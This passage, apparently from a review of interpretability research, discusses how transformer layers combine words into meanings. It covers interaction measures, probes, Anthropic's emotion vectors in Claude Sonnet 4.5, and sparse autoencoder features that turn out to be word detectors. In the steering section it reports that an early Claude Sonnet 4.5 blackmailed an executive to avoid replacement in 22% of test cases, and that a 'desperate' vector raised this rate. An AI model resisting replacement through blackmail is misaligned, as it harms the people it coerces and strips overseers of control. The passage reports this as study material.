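Negation is an extreme case. If the rows are "good" and "bad", the columns are "without *not*" and "with *not*", and the entries are the correct signs, then every row and column averages zero. The whole pattern is interaction, so no sum of word weights could reproduce it. A growing interaction therefore suggests that a model is combining words and not just adding them up.

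Houghton and colleagues applied the formula to six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used 78 English words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects, with at least ten occurrences in each role. Random differences between contexts could look like an interaction, so they estimated each part twice, from separate halves of the data, and counted only what the halves had in common.

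At layer 0, the interaction accounted for 0.0009 to 0.0088 of the structure, measured as a share of squared length. It had to be close to zero because no attention step had yet added information about how the word was used. The share then rose with depth to between 0.05 and 0.24. The table gives the ranges across the six models at the end of this rise.

| | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
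| Noun or verb | 0.657–0.846 | 0.039–0.078 | 0.096–0.245 |
| Subject or object | 0.828–0.904 | 0.050–0.098 | 0.045–0.094 |

Word identity remained by far the largest part. These shares also leave out everything specific to a single sentence, which accounted for 56% to 72% of the variation between individual uses.

The interaction was more than noise left over from the averaging. In the largest model of each family, Houghton and colleagues removed the word effect and the direction, shared by all the words, that separates the two classes. Probes could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 90% to 94% accuracy, and its subject uses from its object uses with 80% to 84%, where chance was 50%. The models thus represent the difference between noun and verb partly in a general way and partly in a way specific to each word.

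Some of the interaction may be a by-product of the architecture. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which the effects of word and class simply added up. Networks with a non-linear step still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This interaction was much smaller than in the language models, with a median of 0.0056 in the widest networks.

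A larger reservation is that a neighbouring word often reveals a word's grammatical class. "Walk" is a noun after "the" and usually a verb after "to", so a table of bigrams could produce much of this interaction. The measurements show that words and contexts combine as depth increases, but they don't show that the result is a concept.

### From single objects to analogies

Bogdan's experiments with Llama-3.2-3B also tested combinations that are harder to capture with a table of neighbouring words. In one experiment, each text paired a food with an animal, as in "A leaf and a deer", and a classifier predicted whether the animal would eat the food. Bogdan trained the classifier on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the other way round, after normalising the activations for each food. A classifier that had only learned to label plants as eaten would have failed on the carnivores. The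 information was clearest at layer 10, later than the features of single objects.

In the analogies, a valid text was "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", and an invalid one was "Like a seed and a tree, a chicken and an egg". Both contain the same words and the same pairs. Bogdan also included reversed versions of each valid analogy, so "a chicken and an egg" appeared in valid texts too, after "a tree and a seed". Neither half alone predicts the label, and a classifier that scored the halves separately and added the scores would perform at chance.

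Overall, features of single objects were clearest in layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15. This order fits the ladder, but the last two ranges overlap and the analogy dataset contained only 50 analogies. Probes also show only where a linear classifier can extract something most easily, which may not be where the model computes it.

### Building 171 emotion vectors

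The most detailed study of how context changes a representation from layer to layer is about emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had the model write short stories about a character who feels it, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. To check the stories, they read a sample of ten for each of 30 emotions.

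They then ran the stories through the same model and averaged the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. From the average for each emotion they subtracted the average across all emotions. The results sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so they also recorded activations on neutral transcripts, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation there, and removed these from the vectors. In symbols,

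$$v_e = (I - PP^{\top})(\bar{x}_e - \bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, $\bar{x}$ is the average across emotions, and the columns of $P$ are the neutral directions. The projection of an activation onto $v_e$ measures how strongly the emotion is present. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings also hold without the cleaning step.

In a large collection of ordinary documents, each vector was most active in passages that illustrated its emotion. Adding the "desperate" vector to the stream would directly raise the scores of tokens such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". The vectors also responded to user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog that died that morning after fourteen years.

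The arrangement of the vectors resembled the one psychologists have found in people's ratings of emotions. The vectors varied most along a direction from negative to positive emotions, which correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81 across 45 emotions. Another direction separated intense from quiet emotions and correlated with human ratings of intensity at 0.66.

### How far fixed word vectors get

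None of this requires the model to combine words. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embedding model might reveal a similar arrangement if applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone.

Barenholtz tested whether static word embeddings can recognise emotions in such stories. The original stories are not public, so he used stories that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had written for 12 emotions from the same instructions. Removing those that named an emotion left 709 stories. He built emotion vectors in nearly the same way, but used averages of static word vectors instead of activations. On topics held out from training, these emotion vectors distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88.

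Averages of fixed word vectors cannot combine meanings, so the classifier must have relied on words that tend to accompany an emotion, like "funeral" in Keeman's vignettes. A small model may write more predictable stories than Claude, which would make the task easier for word vectors. Even so, the result shows that recognising an unnamed emotion is weak evidence of a concept.

Replications of the arrangement in other models add little on this point. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes 171 emotion vectors from a compressed version of Gemma4-31B. The contrast between negative and positive emotions accounted for 32% to 39% of the variation among these vectors at every layer examined from 5 to 55. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) also reports an emotional structure that is stable across layers and generalises to eight datasets of real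 text.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the similarities between emotion vectors changed little from the early-middle layers to the late ones. If these similarities are already set by the early-middle layers, later layers mainly change which emotion is active at a given word.

### Changing the context and keeping the words

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with prompts that differ in only one or a few words. One template was "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with X ranging from safe to dangerous doses. They measured the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the "afraid" vector rose and the "calm" vector fell as the dose increased.

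The researchers then followed four kinds of prompt through the layers.

| What differs between the prompts | Position | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 or 8000 mg of Tylenol | From the digit onwards | No clear difference | "Terrified" is higher for 8000 mg |
| "Hard" or "good" in the previous sentence | An identical sentence about a party | Very little difference | "Happy" is higher after "good" |
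| Feeling or not feeling an emotion | The word for the emotion | Similar activation | Near zero if negated |
| Which of two people the text mentions again | The second mention | Low activation | That person's emotion rises |

The Tylenol prompt for this test was cheerfully worded. The user has taken 1000 mg in one version and 8000 mg in the other, feels "really great", is no longer in pain, and asks for help getting more Tylenol. A detector for positive or negative words would score both versions alike. The model has to connect the number with the drug to tell them apart.

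The model reads the digit before it reads "Tylenol", so a difference that reflects the danger of the dose can arise only at the drug's name or later, unless the model has predicted what will follow. The contrast was in fact largest later, at the colon before the reply.

The model could still be using a pattern learned from overdose warnings, one that links the number to the drug even with other words between them. A useful control would put the same digits in front of something harmless, such as 8000 mg of sugar. If "terrified" stayed low, we could rule out a simple response to large numbers. To rule out a stored association with the drug, we would need an unusual case, such as a dose given as a number of tablets of a stated strength.

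In the next prompt, a user who has been married for ten years says that things have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then announces an anniversary party. The sentence about the party is identical in both versions, so any difference there must have come from the earlier words through attention. The difference was largest at "throwing", near the start of that sentence, and persisted at a low level through the rest. This is good evidence that late layers carry the mood of earlier text forward. But a model that only copied the pleasantness of "hard" or "good" to later positions would give the same result, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the model combines meanings.

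The layer at which negation affects the activations depends on the position in the text. At the word for the emotion, early layers responded about equally to "feeling" and "not feeling" it, and the activation for the negated version dropped to near zero only by the late layers. Early layers already distinguished the two versions at the later word "now", but at the colon before the reply, the difference appeared only in later layers.

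A drop to zero also doesn't prove that the model has combined "not" with the emotion. If "happy" adds 1 to the happiness score and "not" subtracts 1, the score for "not happy" is also zero. Scores for other emotions can distinguish the two cases. If the model were only adding the words' separate effects, "not" would lower the sadness score by just as much, whereas a model that combined the two words would lower the happiness score in particular.

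The clearest evidence that layers combine meaning comes from the prompts about two people. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions, each followed by a statement that mentions both people again. A sentence of this form might be "The nurse is calm but the patient is terrified". When the text mentioned one of the people again, the model's representation of that person's emotion was weak in early layers and grew stronger in later ones, while its representation of the other person's emotion stayed weak.

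Both emotion words appear in the text, so a model that only recorded which emotions were mentioned would activate both. The model has to connect each emotion with the right person, much as it has to track who saved whom in the sentences about the lawyer and the author. In sentences with a fixed pattern, a fairly simple rule could still do this by finding the earlier mention of the person and copying the emotion word that follows. Scenarios that only imply the emotion, or that place another person's name closer to it, would be harder to solve this way.

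### Understanding the user or preparing a reply

Some of these late differences may reflect the coming reply more than the meaning of the prompt. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages where the assistant's reaction should differ from the user's mood, such as one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. The emotion scores at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those at the colon before the reply, with a correlation of 0.11. The scores at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for the scores at the end of the message.

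A high value of "terrified" at the colon could therefore mean that the model is about to produce an alarmed answer. Producing one still requires detecting that the dose is dangerous, so this doesn't undermine the evidence of combination, but it does affect what we should call the representation. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words, not the lasting state of the user or the assistant.

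They also searched for a lasting state. They generated dialogues in which a character openly expressed an emotion, hid it, or felt one that was irrelevant to the conversation, and trained a single probe on all of them to classify the emotion as one of 15.

| Dialogue | Accuracy (chance is 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| The speaker expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| The speaker hides the emotion | 76.0% |
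| The speaker discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| The speaker writes a story | 76.0% |
| The speaker discusses other people | 82.6% |

The probe performed well on these held-out dialogues, but its activations were very low on ordinary documents, and the passages with the highest scores had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues, as the harmfulness probes of Wang and colleagues had learned phrasing. If the model does track a character's emotion, it may do so by looking it up again through attention when needed.

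The evidence for the original emotion vectors is stronger because they responded to suitable passages in ordinary documents, and because changing them changed the model's behaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity, the model's preference for that activity rose by 212 points on the Elo scale, which ranks options by pairwise choices. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the size of a vector's effect correlated at 0.85 with how well that vector had predicted the model's preferences without intervention.

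These changes were large, at half the typical length of the residual stream and in several layers at once, but much smaller ones also had an effect. Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement in 22% of cases in one test. Adding the "desperate" vector at up to a tenth of the stream's length raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. The vectors therefore pass the use test for these behaviours. The interventions did not test the layer-by-layer account, which would require blocking the information from "Tylenol" or "not" and checking whether the late response disappears.

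Another limit is that the evidence comes from one closed model, so outside researchers cannot repeat the measurements on the same activations. Most of the layer-by-layer results are plots of individual prompts, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the differences are. Sofroniew and colleagues also think the vectors probably retain some quirks of the generated stories. The open-model replication on Gemma would be more informative if it included the prompts about Tylenol and about two people, because fixed word vectors are least likely to pass those tests.

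### Specific and general categories

If representations became more abstract with each layer, a specific category such as "soda" should become available before a general one such as "beverage". Almeida and colleagues tested this with activation patching in six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their dataset arranged 241 categories of animals, foods and trees into hierarchies.

In one example, the source prompt describes turmeric as a yellow spice and ends with its name. The target prompt begins "The color of a cherry is". The researchers copied the activation at "turmeric" into the position of "cherry", one layer at a time, and measured how much the score $z$ of the answer "yellow" increased:

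$$\Delta(\ell) = z_{\text{yellow}}(\text{patched at layer } \ell) - z_{\text{yellow}}(\text{original})$$

They took the five layers with the largest increases and averaged their layer numbers, giving more weight to larger increases. They then averaged the results over all the nouns in a category to get that category's position in the model. The table shows how often a specific category came earlier than the general category directly above it.

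| Model | Animals | Foods | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 71% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 73% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 50% | 63% | 69% |

Twelve of the 18 results lie between about 61% and 78%. An arbitrary order would give 50%, and a strict hierarchy would give nearly 100%. Almeida and colleagues interpret the results as moderate support for a hierarchy, and note that the order depends on the model and the type of category. In Llama-2-7B, the general category of tree usually came first. The researchers suggest that the hierarchy of trees is flatter than the others, but the same trees gave 89% in Gemma-2-9B.

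The method also measures something other than when a category emerges. The target prompts ask for a characteristic property such as color, not for a category. And when a noun is a single token, copying its activation from the earliest layers amounts to replacing the word in the prompt, so the answer would change even though the model had not yet computed anything about turmeric. A category's position may therefore depend on how long its nouns' activations remain useful at that place in the text, as well as on when the category forms. Word frequency may matter too, since it was associated with the order in 6 of the 12 combinations the researchers could check.

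### Rises, dips and a return to words

Bogdan found a more direct conflict with the ladder when he repeated his experiments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Information about relations and analogies was clearest in layers 12 to 16, weakened markedly, then peaked again in layers 25 to 33. Both peaks appeared in all four experiments of this type, most distinctly in the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs.

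In another set of experiments, Bogdan added about 100 words of unrelated filler after each short text and trained classifiers on the last word of the filler. The classifiers could still detect, for instance, whether two objects at the beginning were related. In the 70B model, information about the distant text increased in the layers where information about the nearby words dipped. Those layers may be collecting context from further back.

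The filler experiments also show that information in deep layers need not be abstract. Whether a church is related to an organ is no more abstract a question when filler puts those words a hundred positions earlier, yet in both models the information appeared in deeper layers with the filler than without it. Distance can therefore produce the same shift as abstraction, and it may partly explain the delay in Claude's response to "hard" or "good".

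Bogdan suggests that the 70B model either moves up and down in abstraction or runs several hierarchies in parallel. A dip in a classifier's accuracy doesn't mean the model has lost the information, because other content could temporarily make it harder to extract. He attributes the double peak to scale, but he compared only two models, and the 70B model had also received chat training. Testing base models of increasing size would show whether scale is responsible.

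The final layers also depart from the ladder. In Llama-3.2-3B, information about single objects declined after its early peak and rose again just before the output, which Bogdan interprets as a return from abstract content to the specific words the model must predict. The logit lens results from Llama 2 fit this interpretation, since the language of the answer became dominant only in the last layers. A pattern found near the output may therefore reflect the next word more than the meaning of the text. This was also a problem for Keeman's emotion patches.

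## Whether individual features detect words or concepts

A probe tests for a property that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into thousands of features without labels, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and the grammatical features shared across languages. These features seem to represent concepts, but a feature with a convincing label can still respond mainly to a word.

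### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature activations $f_i$, and the decoder uses them to rebuild $x$:

$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has a direction $d_i$, and $f_i$ is the amount of that direction in the rebuilt activation. A dictionary usually has many more features than $x$ has entries, for example 65,536 features for 4,096 entries. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

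$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero for any token. Without it, the network could rebuild the activation from thousands of features that mean nothing individually. Some newer dictionaries drop the penalty and keep only the largest feature activations, for example an average of 128 per token.

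No term in this loss measures meaning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that the sparsity penalty can even favour a cue word over the reasoning it accompanies. In their simplified model, a reasoning text adds two components to the activation. One is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait". The other varies with the wording and steps of the argument and extends over many directions.

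Suppose both components have a length of about 1 and the varying one is spread over 100 directions, so its typical entry is 0.1. Even if the dictionary contains exactly the right directions, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.6$ shrinks every entry by 0.3 and sets entries smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps 0.7 of its length, while the varying component keeps on average less than 0.3% of its squared length, according to the formula Ma and colleagues derive.

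They offer this to motivate their experiments, not as a full account of training. The model also assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the dictionary could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue.

### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, researchers run many texts through the model, collect the ones that activate the feature most strongly, and ask a person or a language model what those texts have in common. Suppose the top ten are all mathematical solutions in which the writer abandons one approach and tries another, and all ten contain the word "wait". A detector for that word could have produced this list, so the label "backtracking" could be wrong even though it fits every text.

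Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, a different team from the one that tested the harmfulness probes, give two sentences that would separate the explanations:

| Text | Contains "wait" | Changes a plan |
|---|---|---|
| A typical top-ten text | yes | yes |
| "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" | no | yes |
| "Please wait by the entrance" | yes | no |

Sentences like the last two are rare in a collection of mathematical solutions, so the top ten would probably include neither.

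Researchers often check a feature's label on further texts. Wang and colleagues gave a language model each label with eight texts, four of which activated the feature, and asked which texts should activate it. This test catches labels that are vague or wrong about the topic, but it misses the error above if the active texts contain both the word and the change of plan and the inactive texts contain neither. The labelling instructions can also hide a word detector. Wang and colleagues wanted descriptions of whole passages, so they told the labelling model not to search for a trigger token.

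A feature's label can score well even when the model has learned nothing from text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The features' labels often scored about as well as those from trained models.

Even a random transformer has a distinct starting vector for each token, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers, so a feature can reliably detect "wait". The attention heads also mix in vectors from earlier tokens, which could support rough topic detectors. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the model learned the features in training, and Heap and colleagues recommend random models as a routine baseline.

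However, the scores may be too coarse to show how much better the trained features are. Interventions are more informative. By intervening on Claude's features, Lindsey and colleagues made it give synonyms instead of antonyms. This test wouldn't work on a random transformer, because it gives no sensible answers to change.

### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested features that earlier studies might have called reasoning features. Those studies had looked for features that were more active on written-out reasoning than on other text. Ma and colleagues did the same with 1,000 texts from each of two reasoning collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, and 1,000 ordinary web texts. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text and computed Cohen's $d$:

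$$d = \frac{\text{average on reasoning texts} - \text{average on web texts}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

For each model, layer and reasoning collection, they kept the 100 features with the largest $d$. They then found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into the web texts. In some versions, they placed three tokens at the start of the text, scattered them through it or replaced random words with them. In others, they inserted short sequences, or tokens together with the words that usually came before them. If a feature tracks reasoning, adding "wait" to a news article should barely affect it.

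The table shows how many of the 100 features responded in the experiments with mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest response to any version of the insertion.

| Model and layer | Large effect ($d \ge 0.8$) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 54 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
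| Gemma-3-12B, layer 27 | 38 | 16 | 21 | 25 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 58 | 13 | 19 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |

The paper reports that 45% to 90% of features respond to inserted tokens, but that range includes small effects. Only 23% to 66% of features show large effects. Choosing the strongest result from several versions also raises these numbers. The test shows only that the words are enough to activate a feature, so a feature that responds to "wait" could also respond to changes of plan that don't use the word.

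Ma and colleagues then searched for counterexamples to at most 20 of the features in each experiment that had not responded. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top tokens and most activating texts and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote texts that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and it paraphrased the original reasoning texts. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than 50% of the maximum for the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

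None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as something else. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

This test is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few exceptions. A feature could respond correctly to most ordinary texts and still fail. Applying the same search to a feature with a well-supported meaning, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would show whether any feature can pass.

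A small steering experiment adds little evidence. Ma and colleagues strongly amplified three of the features in Gemma-3-12B, and accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks fell or stayed the same. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, although amplifying one feature cut accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%. A drop that large could mean the intervention damaged the model in general.

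Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison. They accept that some features may respond to both cues and reasoning, and that information about reasoning may be spread across many features or encoded non-linearly.

### Features for a single word

Some features are word detectors by any standard. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for them among 3.9 million features from six models. They examined the 20 tokens that activated each feature most and required three things:

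- The highest activation $v_1$ must clearly exceed the next one, $v_2$, with $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1 \ge 0.3$.
- At least 60% of the 20 tokens must be forms of one word.
- That word must be complete and not a fragment.

One feature that qualified responded to "follow", "follows", "followed" and "following".

In GPT-2 Small, 364 of 294,912 features (about 0.12%) met these conditions. Cho and colleagues report 1.48%, but they divided the count from all twelve layers by the number of features in one layer. The dictionary for layer 0, where the residual stream still consists mostly of information about the current token, contained 331 of the 364. The conditions are strict. The first excludes a feature that responds equally to "follow" and "Follow", and allowing word fragments raises the count to 4,227.

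By this method, single-token features were 46 times as common in the GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B as in the LlamaScope dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. But the LlamaScope dictionaries had been converted to a different activation function, which changed the activations that the method relies on. Cho and colleagues therefore also used a second method, which identifies features whose direction $d_i$ aligns much more closely with one token's starting vector than with any other. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

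| Model | Dictionary family | Single-token features | Share of all features | Layers where removal had a significant effect | Features whose word roughly kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 2,626 | 0.62% | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 4,574 | 0.56% | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 3,206 | 0.75% | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 2,872 | 0.27% | 31 of 32 | 98% |

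The gap between GemmaScope and LlamaScope is now about two- or threefold. But these shares don't measure how common word detectors are, because the second method keeps only the top 1% of each layer's features on its main measure. This 1% limit may explain why six of eight kinds of dictionary for one layer of Gemma-2-2B gave shares between 0.92% and 0.99%. Cho and colleagues took the similar shares as evidence that the choice of activation function made little difference in that layer.

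To test whether the models use these features, Cho and colleagues subtracted $f_i d_i$ from the residual stream wherever a feature was active and measured how much this changed the score of the feature's word as the next token. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, the score fell significantly more than when they removed other features of similar strength. They had chosen features that resemble the word's own vector, and removing any such feature might lower the score. But in eight of nine further tests, the effect was also larger than for other features with a similar resemblance.

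The effects were small and depended on depth. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, removing a feature lowered the word's score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.26 cuts the word's odds by about 23%. Removing features in early layers disrupted the layers that followed more than removing them in late layers did.

The table's last column shows how often the word's rank stayed within twice its earlier value. Cho and colleagues read the rank with the logit lens at the same layer. They conclude from the high LlamaScope figures that other features compensate for the missing one, and that how a dictionary was trained affects how necessary its features seem. But LlamaScope covers only Llama-based models and GemmaScope only Gemma models, so the models themselves could cause the difference. A comparison of BatchTopK and GemmaScope on the same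 Gemma models found a smaller difference between the dictionaries.

Word detectors are not evidence against concepts. A language model needs to know which word it has just read, whatever else it represents.

### How many features does a surface rule explain?

The counts of single-token features leave out detectors for phrases, punctuation and formatting. For a broader survey, Wang and colleagues trained several dictionaries on activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and drew 1,000 features at random from each. A language model judged ten strongly activating texts per feature, all from different documents, with no information about which dictionary the feature came from.

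A feature passed if one concept explained at least six of the ten texts and no single surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, a name or a punctuation pattern, could explain the pattern. In the standard dictionary, which encodes each token separately, 17.2% of features passed. The other 82.8% are not all word detectors, because a feature also failed if the judge found no rule that covered six texts.

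Wang and colleagues expected better results from dictionaries that encode longer stretches of text. They divided documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and averaged the activations over each chunk. A Mean-Chunk dictionary rebuilds this average $\mu_A$. A Cross-Chunk dictionary uses it to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk, $\mu_B$:

$$L_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{x}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{cross}} = \lVert \hat{x}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

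The full losses also include a term that revives unused features. The model processes the two chunks separately, so neither contains information from the other. The chunks usually share a subject but not exact wording, so features for the subject should be more useful for the prediction than features for specific words.

In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 34.8% of features passed the census, twice the share in the standard one. With samples of 1,000, chance can't explain a gap this large. But the census checks only for a single surface rule, so a feature that responds to any of "urn", "coffin" and "funeral" could pass as a concept of grief. This favours the Mean-Chunk dictionary, because averaging over a chunk dilutes each word and accumulates related ones, which helps a feature detect such a list. A word-count classifier trained to predict when each feature is active would show how many of the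 passing features only detect lists of words.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues addresses part of this problem. For backtracking and four other kinds of reasoning, they selected one feature from each dictionary and tested it on passages rewritten without the usual cue words. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the features from two token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5%. The test was harder for the token-level features because the rewriting removed the words that had activated them. The Mean-Chunk result is still notable because it came from a single feature of the kind that Ma and colleagues failed to find. However, that feature may depend on other words that tend to occur when plans fail.

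### What a dictionary misses

Evidence suggests that some dictionaries contain mostly word detectors, at least for some ways of choosing features. This doesn't show that the model itself has only word detectors, just as a probe that has learned phrasing doesn't show that the model fails to encode harmfulness. In the worked example above, the activation contained the full varying component of reasoning, and the sparsity penalty removed it.

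The census also counts against the second conclusion, because the share of features that passed doubled while the model and layer stayed the same. But this is weaker evidence that the model represents concepts than it may seem, because the researchers averaged the activations. A Mean-Chunk feature can therefore combine information from hundreds of positions, even if the model never combines that information at any single position.

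Readouts that use single words can also miss concepts that span several words. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. A method similar to the logit lens ranked "black" eighth among the tokens at layer 24. They then had the model read "black hole" in a separate prompt, derived a direction from those activations, and found that this direction matched the original activation better than any single token did.

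The direction for a phrase was more than an average of its parts. In one test, words such as "airport" were split into two tokens, and the resulting directions were compared with those of 500 whole words. The resulting direction was closest to that of the correct word in at least 98% of cases, compared with at most 67% for an average of the two pieces. Replacing one phrase's direction with another's also moved the models' answers towards the new phrase.

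Even a feature that points in the direction of a word may respond to more than the word. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) compared the vectors for class names such as "France" with those for texts that only imply the class, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four datasets, 86% to 98% of the attention heads in Llama 3 8B gave the name a vector more similar to those for texts about its own class than to those for texts about other classes. Saurez and colleagues also report that autoencoder features align with such directions. A detector for the string "France" would not produce the similarity between the name and the texts, but word associations could, because "Eiffel Tower" and "France" often occur together.

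The most direct evidence that models have more than single-word detectors comes from probes that use the whole activation. Deng's, for example, recognised paraphrases that could not be identified by counting shared words.

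## Measuring what each attention head contributes

Deng's probes use the whole activation, which is a sum that includes the output of every attention head and MLP up to that layer. Researchers can therefore split a probe's score into each component's contribution, which helps them find which heads bring words together and which MLPs combine them.

### Splitting a probe's score

The residual stream at position $i$ is the starting vector $e_i$ plus the outputs of all heads $h$ and MLPs $\ell$ so far:

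$$x_i = e_i + \sum_h o_{h,i} + \sum_\ell m_{\ell,i}$$

A linear probe's score therefore has one term for each component:

$$w\cdot x_i + b = w\cdot e_i + \sum_h w\cdot o_{h,i} + \sum_\ell w\cdot m_{\ell,i} + b$$

For example, a toy model might have one layer, three heads and one MLP, with a residual stream of three entries that represent killing, a person and harm. A harmfulness probe on this stream has weights $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1)$ and an offset of −1.

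In "How can I kill a person?", the starting vector at "person" is $(0, 1, 0)$, with entries for killing, a person and harm. Head 1 attends to "kill" and adds $(1, 0, 0)$. Heads 2 and 3 add 0.1 and −0.2 to the harm entry. The MLP then adds $2\max(0,\ k + p - 1)$ to the harm entry, where $k$ and $p$ are the killing and person entries, so it responds only if both are present.

| Term in the probe's score | "kill a person" | "kill a Python process" | "kill a person", without head 1 |
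|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| MLP | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offset | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 1.9 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The MLP's term is the largest and accounts for most of the difference between the two requests. Head 1's term is the same in both, but without head 1, the MLP has nothing to combine and the probe misses the harmful request.

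### Direct and indirect effects

A head's direct effect on the score is its own term, which is 0.5 for head 1. Its indirect effect is the change it causes in the terms of later components, which is 2.0 here. Removing the head lowers the score by the sum, 2.5. A head can have no direct effect and still be essential if later layers use its output.

The terms in the table add up to the score, but the effects of removing components do not. Removing the starting vector lowers the score by 2.5, removing head 1 lowers it by 2.5, and removing the MLP lowers it by 2.0. These effects add up to 7.0, although all the components together raise the score by only 2.9. We therefore can't interpret the effect of removing a component as its share of the score.

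Normalisation also complicates the measurement. Models rescale the stream before each component uses it, by a factor that depends on everything in the stream, and some probes use the rescaled vector too. If researchers fix the factor at its value in the original run, the terms add up again. But if they remove a head and the stream's length falls from 10 to 8, the rescaling makes every remaining term 25% larger.

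Researchers measure a single head's total effect by ablating or patching it. Zero-ablation sets the head's output to zero, while mean-ablation replaces it with its average over many texts, which usually keeps the model closer to its normal state.

In activation patching, the result depends on which prompt the replacement output comes from. Suppose we patch head 1 while the toy model processes "kill a person". If the replacement comes from "help a person", it contains nothing about killing, and the score falls to −0.6, which shows that head 1 matters. If it comes from "kill a Python process", it is the same as the original output, so the score doesn't change and we would miss head 1's contribution.

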